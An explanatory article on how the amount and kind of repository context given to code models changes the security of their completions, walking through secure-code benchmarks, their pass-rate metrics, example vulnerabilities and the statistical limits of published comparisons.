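# How the amount of repository context given to a code model affects the security of its completions

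## What a code model sees, and how its completions are tested

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. One of its most common jobs is completion, which means writing a missing piece of a program. The program usually belongs to a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. An editor or some other tool decides which parts of the repository go into the model's input. Whatever goes in besides the task itself is the repository context. Tool makers have mostly chosen that context to make the new code work, and researchers have begun to test, with real projects and real exploits, whether it also makes the code harder to attack.

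### One function, three prompts

Take an invented C program that receives messages over a network. The file `message.c` contains a function that reads the sender's name, and the body of the function is missing:

```c
/* message.c */
int read_name(struct reader *r, size_t len,
              char *out, size_t out_size)
{
    /* MISSING: copy the name into out and end it with a
       zero byte. Return 0 on success, -1 on failure. */
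}
```

Here `r` is the incoming message, `len` is the length the sender claims for the name, and `out` is a block of memory with room for `out_size` bytes. The missing code is called the masked region, and `message.c` is called the target file. The missing code should call the project's existing helper for copying bytes out of a message, which is in another file.

At the narrowest level, the prompt contains only the function printed above. It doesn't include the helper's name or the contents of `struct reader`, so the model has to guess them.

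At the next level the prompt holds the whole target file. This is in-file context, and here it includes a neighbouring function:

```c
int read_id(struct reader *r, char *id)
{
    return take_bytes(r, id, 4);
}
```

Now the helper's name and the order of its arguments are visible, though its behaviour is still hidden. The widest of the three prompts adds cross-file context, in this case the helper's definition:

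```c
/* reader.c */
int take_bytes(struct reader *r, char *dst, size_t n)
{
    if (n > r->left) return -1;   /* message too short */
    memcpy(dst, r->pos, n);
    r->pos += n;
    r->left -= n;
    return 0;
}
```

The definition settles a point that the other two prompts leave open. `take_bytes` refuses to read past the end of the message, but it has no idea how much room there is at the destination, so the caller has to check. A good completion is four lines long:

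```c
    if (len >= out_size) return -1;
    if (take_bytes(r, out, len) != 0) return -1;
    out[len] = '\0';
    return 0;
```

Without its first line the function still works for every ordinary name. A very long name overwrites whatever lies in memory after `out`.

*CROSSCODEEVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of how context from other files changes a completion. A model given only a Python test file to complete called a nonexistent method, `convert_camel_to_snake`, based on the test's name. When the prompt also included the relevant class from another file, the model wrote the correct name, `camel_to_snake`. To find places where a completion depends on another file automatically, Ding and colleagues replaced each import from the same project with an empty class and ran a checker over the file. Any name that the checker then reported as undefined had to come from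 elsewhere in the project.

### Why models rarely get the whole project

Most projects are too big to show to a model in full, so the context has to be selected. A model's input is measured in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CASE-BENCH, a set of 145 completion tasks from 51 open-source projects. The median project has 86,000 lines of code, or 1.1 million tokens. Only 6% of the projects fit into 128,000 tokens, the context window of many models from 2024.

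Windows have grown since then, though not enough for the median project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Long prompts are also expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a prompt that used the full allowance would cost about $18, even if the completion were only ten lines long. Anthropic's leading public model has a window of one million tokens and costs $8 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. Some projects are far too large for any window. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) drew on repositories with a median of 70,000 lines and a mean of 650,000; the largest has 37 million.

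Even when a whole project fits in the context window, it may be better to include only part of it. Anthropic states in its *Context windows* guide that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, cites evidence that whole-repository prompts can match or beat selected excerpts on small, well-structured projects, but that excerpts work better as projects become larger and more complex.

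In experiments, "the full project" often means a long excerpt from it. The widest fixed prompt in the CASE-BENCH study includes code from the target file's directory, then from directories further out, until the context window is full. It averages 118,000 tokens of repository code, about a tenth of the median project.

### How tools pick the context

A retriever picks pieces of the repository to show the model. The simplest kind matches words. BM25, a ranking formula from document search, scores each piece by the words it shares with a query, which is typically the code around the gap. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long pieces lose points for their length. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) treats each function in the repository as one document, uses the function with the gap as the query, and shows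 the model the five best matches. Ding and colleagues instead cut files into ten-line fragments and put the top five before the in-file prompt as comments.

Embedding search matches code more loosely, by meaning. A trained encoder turns each piece of code into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that pieces with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever ranks pieces by the cosine of the angle between each piece's vector and the query's. For `read_name`, it might find a function that copies a title or an address, even if the variable names are quite different.

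Both methods retrieve code by similarity, but a function may not resemble the helpers it calls. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that BM25 and an embedding model missed 40–60% of the definitions that the function to be written depended on. The alternative is to parse the project into functions, classes and variables, record which file imports what, and fetch definitions along those links. That would retrieve `take_bytes`. But the calls that matter most are in the unwritten code, so Le-Anh and colleagues trained a small model to predict which definitions a function will need from its signature and description. They also kept BM25, because similar code shows how the project uses its helpers.

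A coding agent is a model that uses tools to search, read and run a repository over many steps before it finishes an edit. An agent working on `read_name` could search for `take_bytes`, open `reader.c`, read the definition and then write the missing lines. Yu and colleagues test such agents, and they also use agents only as retrievers, passing the regions an agent selected to a model that writes the code in one go. Their main comparison of retrievers caps the selected context at 8,000 tokens, less than 1% of the median project.

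### From a vulnerability fix to a test

To tell whether a completion is safe, researchers need to know what can go wrong at that point in the program, as they do where a vulnerability has already been found. Public records called CVEs identify individual vulnerabilities, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of their types. The flaw in `read_name` would fall under CWE-120, which covers copying into a buffer without checking the size of the input.

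Suppose `read_name` once lacked its size check and a developer later added it. Benchmark builders can use that fix to locate the vulnerable code. They prefer compact fixes and reproducible bugs, and they discard many candidates. Yu and colleagues began with 1,236 records, picked 236 candidates and kept 144. They dropped 41 because the old versions no longer built and another 30 because the exploits no longer worked. Shen and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible C and C++ bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs malformed input until they crash. They kept only bugs whose fixes changed a single function.

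Next the builders remove the region that the fix changed. The median gap in CASE-BENCH is ten lines. If the fix added one `if` statement and the builders removed only that statement, the model would have nothing to write but the security check. In such cases Shen and colleagues also remove neighbouring code. Builders also remove traces of the answer, such as the commit history. Yu and colleagues leave the rest of the project as it was before the fix, so other functions with the same flaw may remain visible to the model.

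The model also needs a description of what to write, which has to be neutral about security. For example, it can say "Copy the name into `out` and end it with a zero byte" but not "Make sure the name fits". Shen and colleagues had a language model draft each description from both the vulnerable and the fixed code, then edited out any security instructions by hand. Wu and colleagues had a language model draft theirs without giving it the fix. A separate run of the same model, which was given the fix, checked every clause for leaks and for wording that pushed towards the flawed design, and then five security experts did the same.

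Once the model has filled the gap, the benchmark software rebuilds the project and runs functional tests, which check that the code does its job. Shen and colleagues reuse the project's own tests. To find the relevant ones, they insert a print statement into the target function, run the whole test suite and see which tests trigger it. Yu and colleagues had experts write their tests and made sure that code that rejects every input fails them.

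The last test is the proof-of-concept exploit, an input or request that triggers the known vulnerability, showing that it is present. For `read_name`, it could be a message with a 5,000-byte name, sent to a program that has set aside 64 bytes for the name. In SecRepoBench, a crash means the completion is vulnerable. CASE-BENCH also covers web applications, where the sign of a vulnerability may be an action the user had no permission to take.

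The tests themselves also need to be checked. The functional tests should pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed versions of the project, and the exploit should succeed only on the vulnerable one. All 145 CASE-BENCH tasks meet these conditions. Yu and colleagues also asked a reviewer who had not seen the fix to write a different secure solution for each task, and 143 of those passed. Wu and colleagues found that many of the tests they had inherited inspected the text of the source code, so a completion could sometimes pass a security test by including the right comment. The experts rewrote the tests to check how the program behaves when it runs. As a control, they pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required that version to fail.

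### Four outcomes and three rates

Each completion ends in one of four ways. The table applies them to `read_name`, with invented counts for ten completions.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not build | The project no longer compiles or starts | Calls `copy_bytes`, which does not exist | 2 |
| Incorrect | It builds, but a functional test fails | Forgets the zero byte at the end | 2 |
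| Correct but exploitable | Every functional test passes and the exploit succeeds | Copies the name without the size check | 4 |
| Secure | Every functional test passes and the exploit fails | Checks the size, then copies | 2 |

"Secure" has a narrow sense here. The completion withstood one particular attack, and it may have other flaws.

The functional pass rate is the share of completions that pass the functional tests: four plus two out of ten, or 60%. The secure pass rate is the share that pass both the functional tests and the security test, which is 20%. The correct-but-exploitable rate is 40%. Code that passes the functional tests either withstands the exploit or does not, so the first figure is always the sum of the other two:

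functional pass rate (60%) = secure pass rate (20%) + correct-but-exploitable rate (40%)

All three rates are calculated over all ten completions, including those that never built. Papers write the functional rate as pass@1 or FuncPass@1 and the secure rate as secure-pass@1 or SecPass@1, where the 1 stands for a single attempt. Yu and colleagues run every task three times and average the runs, so a task with two secure runs gets a secure score of two thirds. They then average the scores across tasks.

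Counting only the completions that survive the exploit would be misleading because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. For example, a version of `read_name` that always returns -1 is useless but immune to long names.

The functional pass rate can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a retriever adds the definition of `take_bytes` to the prompt, and the two completions that did not build now call the right helper but leave out the size check. The functional pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while the secure pass rate stays at 20%. The share of working completions that an attacker can exploit rises from four in six to six in eight.

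## Why a missing definition, type or rule could lead to a vulnerability

Whether a few lines of code are safe usually depends on the rest of the program. `read_name` has to check the size only because `take_bytes` doesn't. Shen and colleagues give the example of an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its variable. The danger depends on what the program then does with that number. Context matters for reviewing code too. According to *SECODEPLT* (2024), a benchmark for writing, checking and repairing code, a model that sees a harmless function without the definition of one of its arguments may flag it as vulnerable as a precaution.

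Missing context could lead to a vulnerability when a secure completion depends on a fact about the project that isn't in the model's context. The model then has to rely on what it learned about the project in training, on general knowledge of secure programming, or on a guess. If it gets the fact wrong, the compiler and functional tests can miss the mistake because it matters only for input that an attacker would send, and the vulnerable code stays in the program.

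Any of these steps can fail. The model may have memorized the project correctly, or it may add the right check as a general precaution. The compiler or the tests may also catch the mistake, with a likelihood that depends on the kind of fact that is missing. Some missing facts are names and types, such as a helper's name or a structure's fields. Others are constraints imposed by code elsewhere, such as the largest value a routine can handle. The rest are project policies about who may do what.

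### Names and types

In `struct reader`, the field that counts the unread bytes is called `left`. A model that hasn't seen the structure might write `r->remaining`. The compiler rejects the unknown field, so the project doesn't build and there is no program to attack.

Shen and colleagues catalogued the compiler errors made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, the strongest of the 19 models they tested in 2025 and by now several generations old. They gave the model the function with the gap and five functions retrieved with BM25, and told it to write secure code. Counting each type of error once per completion, they found 148 compiler errors. In the largest group, 41 errors (27.7%), the code used a field that the structure didn't have. Another 33 were undeclared identifiers, and 12 were nonexistent functions, data types or class members. Together, these invented names make up 58% of the total.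 Shen and colleagues argue that a retriever could prevent the errors in the largest group by adding the structure's definition or an example of its use. This wouldn't help with the eight completions that hit the output limit or the eight that repeated a line next to the gap.

Some of the 33 undeclared identifiers may come from memorised code and have little to do with missing context. Shen and colleagues had renamed one local variable in every function to stop models from reproducing memorised code. A model that reproduced the original anyway would use the old name, and its code would fail to compile.

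Task 16537 comes from ImageMagick, an image-processing program. The completion had to limit the number of points in a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few control points. It should have called the function `CheckPrimitiveExtent`, but the retriever hadn't found it. The model instead wrote its own limit using `MAGICK_SSIZE_MAX`, a named constant (macro) that the project didn't define, so the code didn't compile.

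The model may have remembered `MAGICK_SSIZE_MAX` from a different version of ImageMagick. The reference documentation for version 7.1.0 includes the macro and shows `CheckPrimitiveExtent` using it. If the tested version had defined the macro, the completion might have compiled, and its security would have depended on whether the limit was low enough.

In version 7.1.0, `CheckPrimitiveExtent` is also in the same file as the routine that traces Bézier curves. If the tested version had the same layout, the target file alone would have supplied the missing function. A prompt can omit a definition even when it is in the same file as the code to be completed.

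Some languages don't detect an invented name until the program runs. In Python, a call to a nonexistent method fails only when that line is executed, so a functional test must run the line to reveal the error. An invented name in a rarely used error handler could go undetected.

A type definition can contain constraints as well as names. Suppose `read_name` copied the name into a field declared as `char name[32]`. A model that hasn't seen the definition might guess the field's name correctly but assume it holds 64 bytes. Its code would then compile and work for short names but overflow the field for longer ones.

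### Constraints held elsewhere

One of the examples in *SECODEPLT* is a function that checks the dimensions of a Nikon raw image, the unprocessed file from a camera, before the program decompresses it. The original code rejected dimensions of zero and dimensions above an upper limit, but it accepted odd widths, which the decompression routine can't handle properly. In simplified form:

```c
if (width == 0 || height == 0 ||
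    width > MAX_WIDTH || height > MAX_HEIGHT)
    return ERROR;
/* also needed: reject the image if width % 2 != 0 */
```

These lines don't show that a width of 4,001 is any worse than 4,000, because the reason is in the decompression routine. For instance, a routine that writes two pixels at a time would run past the end of a row with an odd number of pixels. A functional test that uses a photograph with an even width will pass with or without the extra check.

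To avoid such gaps, the benchmark includes as context the functions and global variables that each vulnerable C or C++ function uses. It identifies them with clangd, a tool that finds where each name in a program is defined. This works when a reference in the code with the gap leads to the code that holds the constraint.

It works less well for CVE-2021-20205, a flaw in libjpeg-turbo. This project provides a library for JPEG images and a command-line program, `cjpeg`, that converts other image formats to JPEG. Each input format has its own reader. A GIF with a width of zero made the program divide by zero. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205* page places the flaw in `cjpeg` and not in the library, and rates availability as the main concern: a crafted GIF can crash the program. DRC's *cjpeg* patch (2021) fixed it by adding the same two lines in both places where the GIF reader takes a width and height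 from the file:

```c
if (width == 0 || height == 0)
    ERREXIT(cinfo, JERR_GIF_EMPTY);
```

The project's other image readers already rejected zero dimensions. A reader for one format wouldn't normally call a reader for another, so following calls from the GIF reader wouldn't lead to those checks, but a search for similar code might find them.

Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rewrite the missing part of the GIF reader from a description that didn't mention zero. They tried four contexts that retrievers had chosen for functionality, none of which contained a check for zero. With each, the model's code passed every functional test, but a zero-width GIF broke it in every run. A fifth retriever, ReACC-Hybrid, which combines word matching with embedding search, found the check in the reader for Targa, another image format. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check in the GIF reader, and its code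 withstood the exploit in every run.

The comparison shows that a single visible check can decide the outcome, but it covers one task, which Yu and colleagues chose as an illustration. They note that the same search could equally have returned a reader without the check. General knowledge could also have replaced context here, if something had prompted the model to consider a width of zero. Checking for zero is ordinary C, the lines around the gap already use `ERREXIT` to report errors, and a cautious programmer might well distrust any width read from a file.

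Shen and colleagues looked at what was wrong with working but exploitable code more generally. They sorted by hand the 41 completions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking had passed the functional tests and failed the security test:

- Twelve lacked a check. In hunspell, a spell checker, the model's code read a character of a word without first making sure that the position was inside the word.
- Eight allocated memory wrongly. In another ImageMagick task, the model miscalculated the number of points that a Bézier curve needs. The program later used that number to set the size of an array, which then overflowed.
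- Seven contained a check that didn't work. In mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, the model tried to detect integer overflow by looking for a flipped sign or a loss of precision. The developers' version compares the number with the largest allowed value.
- The other 14 fell into 11 smaller categories, such as reading memory before anything had been stored there.

More context might have supplied some of the 12 missing checks, at least where the limit came from code outside the prompt. It probably wouldn't have helped with the hunspell check, because an index must be smaller than the length in every program. In mruby, the model had already identified overflow as a danger. An example from the project might have provided a better test, but the main fault was in the model's reasoning. For the curve, including the later allocation in the prompt could have shown why the number mattered,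 but the model would still have had to do the arithmetic correctly.

A missing write barrier, one of the small categories, is a better candidate. A write barrier is a call that tells an automatic memory manager that an object has changed. Each system has its own convention for when to make the call, which is hard to work out from a single function. Shen and colleagues didn't record whether the prompt already contained the fact that each completion needed, so their counts can't show what share of the 41 would have been prevented by more context.

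### Project policies

Before developers fixed CVE-2022-2732 in OpenEMR, a web application for medical records, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record through the page `add_edit_amendments.php`. The project had a specific permission for amendments but checked it only in another page, `demographics.php`, to control access to a panel. The code in `add_edit_amendments.php` checked a different permission, and only to decide how to display the form. The pages that list and print amendments had no permission check.

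A model that sees only the target file can infer that editing medical records should require some permission, but not which one. Yu and colleagues observed that some completions checked only that the user was logged in, which let in a logged-in attacker. Others required administrator rights, which shut out the clinician who was supposed to have access. The first mistake produces functionally correct but exploitable code, while the second fails a functional test.

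Caution is therefore less useful for access rules than for technical constraints. If a model's code rejects images with a width of zero for no particular reason, legitimate users are unlikely to notice. But if the model invents a strict access rule, the application may stop working for the people who need it. Whoever writes the description can supply the missing fact as easily as a retriever can, for instance by writing "only users with the amendment permission may do this".

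### Why the secure pass rate can fall without more vulnerable code

When a model uses a field name that doesn't exist or omits a necessary check, it produces one fewer secure completion, but only the missing check leaves exploitable code. The following table uses hypothetical numbers and starts from ten completions that all work when the model has every fact it needs.

| Missing from the prompt | Does not build | Correct but exploitable | Secure |
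|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The names of a structure's fields | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A constraint from another file | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Without the field names, half of the completions no longer build. The secure pass rate drops from 40% to 20% and the correct-but-exploitable rate from 60% to 30%, so the exploitable share of working completions stays at 60%. Without the constraint, all the completions still build, but two omit their check. The secure pass rate also drops from 40% to 20%, while the correct-but-exploitable rate rises from 60% to 80%.

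Readers can't distinguish these two situations if an experiment reports only the secure pass rate. If that rate improves when models get more context, the extra definitions may only have helped them write code that compiles. Each completion that now compiles could be either secure or exploitable, so better definitions can raise the rates of both.

Compiler errors may still lead to vulnerabilities indirectly. A developer who sees that `r->remaining` doesn't exist will change it to `r->left`, and a coding agent that can compile the project may do the same. The code then works, but the correction doesn't add a size check if one was missing.

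### How often the needed fact lies outside the file

Two experts judged where a programmer could find the security requirements for each of the 145 tasks in CASE-BENCH, and a third settled their disagreements. For 38 tasks (26%), the description and the target file were enough. For 99 tasks (68%), the programmer would need other code from the repository. For the remaining 8 (6%), none of these sources was enough, so even a perfect choice of repository context would not supply the requirements.

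In these judgements, the "other code" means the safeguards and the path that untrusted input takes to the operation an attacker could misuse with it. Safeguards are repository code that enforces or states the security rule. For OpenEMR, the safeguard is the guard in `demographics.php`.

The experts also sorted the tasks into three levels of locality, by how much a secure solution depends on the repository. The examples for the first two levels are invented.

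| Level | What a secure completion needs | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Generic features of the language | Compare a length with the size of a buffer | 41 |
| L2 | A function or other interface from the project | Call the project's own function for cleaning file paths | 67 |
| L3 | A rule specific to the repository | Require OpenEMR's permission for amendments | 37 |

The level of a task depends on what the model needs to write the protection, not on how it could learn that the protection is necessary. For example, rejecting odd widths takes only a remainder and a comparison, but the reason to reject them is in the decompression routine. A task can therefore depend on context even when generic code is enough to solve it.

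Almost all the access-control tasks are at L3, while most memory-safety tasks are at L1 or L2. On average, the target file contains only 12% of the definitions that the historical fix refers to, although a secure solution may not need the same ones.

These counts support the first step of the argument, because in most CASE-BENCH tasks a secure completion depends on a fact that the target file doesn't reveal. They probably overstate how common this is in everyday programming, since every task comes from a real vulnerability, where human developers had already missed something. Yu and colleagues also kept policies that the repository defines out of the task descriptions. The counts concern what a reader could infer, so a model may still add the right check from habit in some of the 99 tasks.

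### Four ways in which context could change security

A retriever that searches for a missing definition, type or rule will also bring in other code. Yu and colleagues drew four possible effects from earlier research and treated them as hypotheses to test.

Context could make completions more secure by exposing the model to safeguards that it can call or copy, as GPT-5.4 did with the Targa check. Earlier studies found that retrieved interfaces help models write correct code, and that secure examples improve the security of single functions.

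The same tendency to copy can also lead a model to imitate insecure code. An insecure exemplar is repository code that handles the same kind of untrusted input as the gap without the needed check, and that an attacker could exploit in the same way. Such code often closely resembles the gap, so a retriever that searches by similarity is likely to select it. CASE-BENCH's repositories contain at least one insecure exemplar for 74 of the 145 tasks. In previous work, the code around a gap changed the security of a model's suggestions, and vulnerable examples that researchers planted among the retrieved code led models to write vulnerable code.

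Unrelated code or a very long prompt could cause a model to overlook a safeguard, even if the prompt contains no bad examples. On this hypothesis, called dilution, a model that ignores a permission check in a 100,000-token prompt might have used it in a 3,000-token prompt.

The fourth hypothesis, priming, is mainly a problem for interpreting experiments. Security-themed text may change what a model writes even if it has nothing to do with the task. For example, an access check from an unrelated project might lead the model to write safer code in general. If completions became safer after a retriever added security code, it would be unclear whether the cause was a relevant fact in that code or just its security theme. Researchers can estimate the effect of the theme by adding security code from another project as a placebo.

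More context could make completions less safe through either imitation or dilution. Researchers could test which is the cause by replacing an insecure example with irrelevant code of the same length. The harm should disappear if the cause is imitation but remain if it is dilution.

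## Experiments that compare wide context, the current file and no context

Researchers can measure the effect of context on security by giving a model the same task several times, with a different part of the project each time, and comparing the scores. Two teams did this in 2025. Both drew their C and C++ tasks from ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs, but they chose different kinds of context. Both found cases in which more code helped, but their results differed for code from outside the current file.

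### Definitions, the current file or nothing

*SECODEPLT* has tasks in Python, Java and C/C++, but its context comparison uses only the C/C++ tasks. The benchmark dates from October 2024, and the comparison comes from its September 2025 revision.

The widest setting is the default, or "full" context, which contains only the definitions that clangd collects for the target function, far less than the full project. For `read_name`, that would mean `take_bytes`. It would leave out `read_id`, the neighbour that shows how to call `take_bytes`, and any function elsewhere that reads a title and already checks its size. The team worked with single functions because it judged that models couldn't yet handle a large codebase, and it left a repository-level version for future work.

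In the in-file setting, the model gets context only from the current file. The team's one-line description could mean the whole file or just those definitions that happen to be in it. In the last setting, the model gets only the task, with no added context.

| Model | None | In-file | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.6 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| o4-mini | 8.9 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
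| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Mean | 6.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

All five models are from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is regular. Without context, each model lost between 23% and 30% of its default score. On average, adding the current file recovered 1.8 of the 2.2 points lost, and adding the definitions from elsewhere recovered the other 0.4. QwQ-32B was the only model that gained more from the definitions than from the file, and the difference was slight.

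The paper's only comment is that the results demonstrate "the necessity of having context". That is too strong, since every model kept at least 70% of its score with no context.

The 0.4-point difference is hard to distinguish from noise. In the same appendix, the team reran the default setting with extra instructions in the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed the scores by 0.2 or 0.3 points, up for two models and down for three. Adding a longer procedure for analysing the code lowered all five scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Removing the cross-file definitions changed the scores by a similar amount, lowering them by 0.1 to 0.7 points, whereas removing all context lowered them by 1.1 to 4.3 points.

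The table has no error ranges, and readers can't easily work them out because the team made up to ten samples from each original task by rephrasing the description and renaming variables. These samples give much less information than the same number of different bugs would.

### Broken code and vulnerable code in one score

The context table gives one score per cell without naming the metric. In its main experiment, *SECODEPLT* classed the models' code as incorrect, correct but not secure, or correct, and scored it with pass@1. The scores in the table are therefore most likely secure pass rates in percent. If they were functional pass rates, the comparison would not measure security.

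Even if the figures are read as secure pass rates, they don't separate code that doesn't work from code that works but is vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.3 points higher with the default context than with none, and that gain could come from fixing either kind. In the main experiment, more than half of the C/C++ code from even the two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, was incorrect, so there was plenty of broken code to fix.

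In the table, these models produced code that passed the tests more often when they had some context. These results don't support the claim that context made working code safer.

### What the no-context prompt may still contain

The task descriptions also complicate the comparison. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the vulnerable function and the definitions that clangd had found, and people then checked them. The descriptions were meant to include enough context to keep models from making things up. A description of `read_name` might therefore mention that the message reader returns -1 when the message is too short, a fact that comes from `reader.c`. A model in the no-context setting would then already have part of the cross-file context. If this happened often, having no context worsens completions by more than the table shows.

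The vulnerable function may have influenced the descriptions too. In the Nikon example, the original code rejected zero dimensions and very large ones but accepted odd widths. A description based on that code could ask for only those two checks. A model that followed it would repeat the flaw in every context setting, which would hide a real security benefit of context.

The default context also has an advantage that no editor could reproduce, because clangd collected it from the complete vulnerable function, including the lines that the team later removed for completion tasks. The prompt could therefore contain the helpers that the missing code used to call. But if the developers' fix introduced a call to a new safeguard, clangd wouldn't have collected that safeguard unless something else in the vulnerable function used it, so the selection favours code that compiles over code that is secure.

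For C/C++ tasks, the team also supplied a stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the vulnerable program crashed. It's unclear whether they did this for writing code or only for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In a writing task, a stack trace would be a strong hint about where a vulnerability could occur.

### Functional tests made by a fuzzer

SecRepoBench uses tests from the projects' own developers, whereas *SECODEPLT* generated its C/C++ tests automatically. It started with the exploit, which is sure to reach the target function, and used two fuzzers (programs that produce many altered inputs) to create variations of it. It then ran the variations on the fixed version of the project and kept those that didn't crash it.

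Such tests are a weak check of whether code works correctly. The team counted a repair to a crashing bug as correct if every test ran without a crash. If it judged completions the same way, a version of `read_name` that always returned -1 could pass.

The tests can also misclassify a vulnerability as a functional error. Suppose the exploit for `read_name` is a message with a 5,000-byte name. A fuzzer might shorten the name to 4,000 bytes. The fixed program rejects that name without crashing, so the message becomes a functional test. A completion that lacks the size check then crashes on this test and is classified as "incorrect", although it handles every ordinary name properly and its only fault is the vulnerability. Even a full breakdown of the scores in the context table would therefore not have fully separated broken code from exploitable code.

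### Five retrieved functions or the whole file

The first version of SecRepoBench, which Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues published in April 2025, has 318 tasks from 27 projects. The danger in just over half of the tasks is a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it reserved while running.

Four models each completed all the tasks with three kinds of context and no advice about security. BM25 and embedding search (often called dense retrieval) each supplied five functions from anywhere in the repository, and the in-file prompt contained the whole target file. Every prompt showed the function with the gap, but none showed it alone, so the experiment compares kinds of context and can't measure the value of having any context at all.

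| Secure pass rate (%) | BM25 | In-file | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 28.0 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| o1 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 8.5 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.8 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Mean | 18.5 | 18.3 | 20.6 |

The means are close together, but OpenAI's o1 did best with the current file, which was the worst choice for the other three models. Dilgren and colleagues call the results mixed and conclude that no standard retrieval method is consistently better.

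Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The sampling error of a score near 25% on 318 tasks is roughly

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 318) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. This is how far the score would typically move if the researchers drew another 318 tasks of the same kind. For the difference between two independent scores, the error is about 3.4 points, so a gap should be near 7 points before it counts as solid evidence. The real threshold may be lower, because all the settings share the same tasks, but the totals don't show which tasks changed from failure to success. It may also be higher, because a third of the tasks come from just two projects, ImageMagick and the network-analysis library nDPI.

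By this standard, Llama's scores are the same in every setting. Claude's lead of 2.8 points with BM25 over the current file is within the noise. Its lead of 8.1 points with embedding search exceeds the noise, as does o1's lead of 7.5 points with the current file over BM25. The small model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite dropped from 27 secure completions with BM25 to 12 with the current file. That gap is only 4.7 points, but it also exceeds the noise because low scores have smaller sampling errors. All three gaps do so only narrowly, and with twelve possible comparisons in the table, one of them could be due to chance. Each model also wrote only one completion per task and setting. The best explanation is still that the models respond differently to the same context.

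Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *SECODEPLT*, it scored 0.7 points higher with cross-file definitions than with the current file, while in SecRepoBench it scored 8.1 points higher with five functions from embedding search. The benchmarks share a source of bugs but differ in their descriptions, tests and prompts, so this doesn't prove that similar functions are more useful than definitions. Because the gains differ so much, neither is a safe estimate of the value of cross-file context.

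Like the other comparison, SecRepoBench makes it hard to separate vulnerable code from broken code, because Dilgren and colleagues give functional pass rates only for BM25. With BM25, Claude's code passed the functional tests in 139 tasks and withstood the exploit in 89 of those, so 50 completions worked but were exploitable. With embedding search, the number that worked and withstood the exploit rose to 106. The retriever may only have helped Claude write more working code, since the published score would be the same if 156 completions worked and 50 were still exploitable. It would also be the same if 139 worked, as before, and the number of exploitable ones fell to 33.

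### Why the settings don't form a scale

The repository prompt doesn't contain everything in the file prompt, so the columns shouldn't be read as steps from narrow to wide context. Five short functions might add up to a hundred lines, while a single source file in a large C project can run to thousands. A retriever that searches the whole repository may therefore give the model much less text than the in-file prompt does. The retrieved functions can also come from the target file, in which case the repository prompt is an excerpt from the file prompt.

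The settings also differ in the kind of code they can contain. Dilgren and colleagues divided the repository into functions, so their retrievers could never return a structure definition or a list of constants on its own. Claude's most frequent compiler error was using a field that doesn't exist, and the retrievers could help with this only by finding a function that used the right field. A whole file can include both structure definitions and constants, although C projects often keep shared structures in separate header files.

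The prompts also differ in layout. In the retrieval prompts, the function with the gap comes first and the other functions follow, while in the in-file prompt that function stays in its usual place in the file, perhaps with hundreds of lines on either side.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's poor result with the whole file could therefore have several causes. The result fits the dilution hypothesis, but the model may also have missed a helpful function from another file or had trouble with a gap in the middle of the prompt. To test for dilution, researchers would have to keep the useful code fixed and vary only the amount of other text around it.

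### The current file in an earlier test of correctness

The three settings in SecRepoBench follow an earlier benchmark, REPOCOD, which tests only whether code works. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, ran models on 980 tasks from Python repositories. For three of the four commercial models, the current file was better than either kind of retrieval:

| Functional pass rate (%) | BM25 | Dense | Current file |
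|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.39 | 17.45 | 19.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 18.47 | 20.71 | 27.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.10 | 15.00 | 18.67 |
| GPT-4o | 27.35 | 27.04 | 26.84 |

With 980 tasks, each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. GPT-4o's results are therefore a tie, while DeepSeek-V2.5's gain of more than six points from the current file is much larger than sampling error would explain. But the open models CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder did better with retrieval. As in SecRepoBench, the best context depended on the model.

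These models are now old, and Python projects differ from C projects in relevant ways. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the security experiments. Choosing between a file and five retrieved functions as context can change a score by several points even when the test doesn't measure security. When a secure pass rate changes by a similar amount, the simplest explanation is that the share of completions that work has changed.

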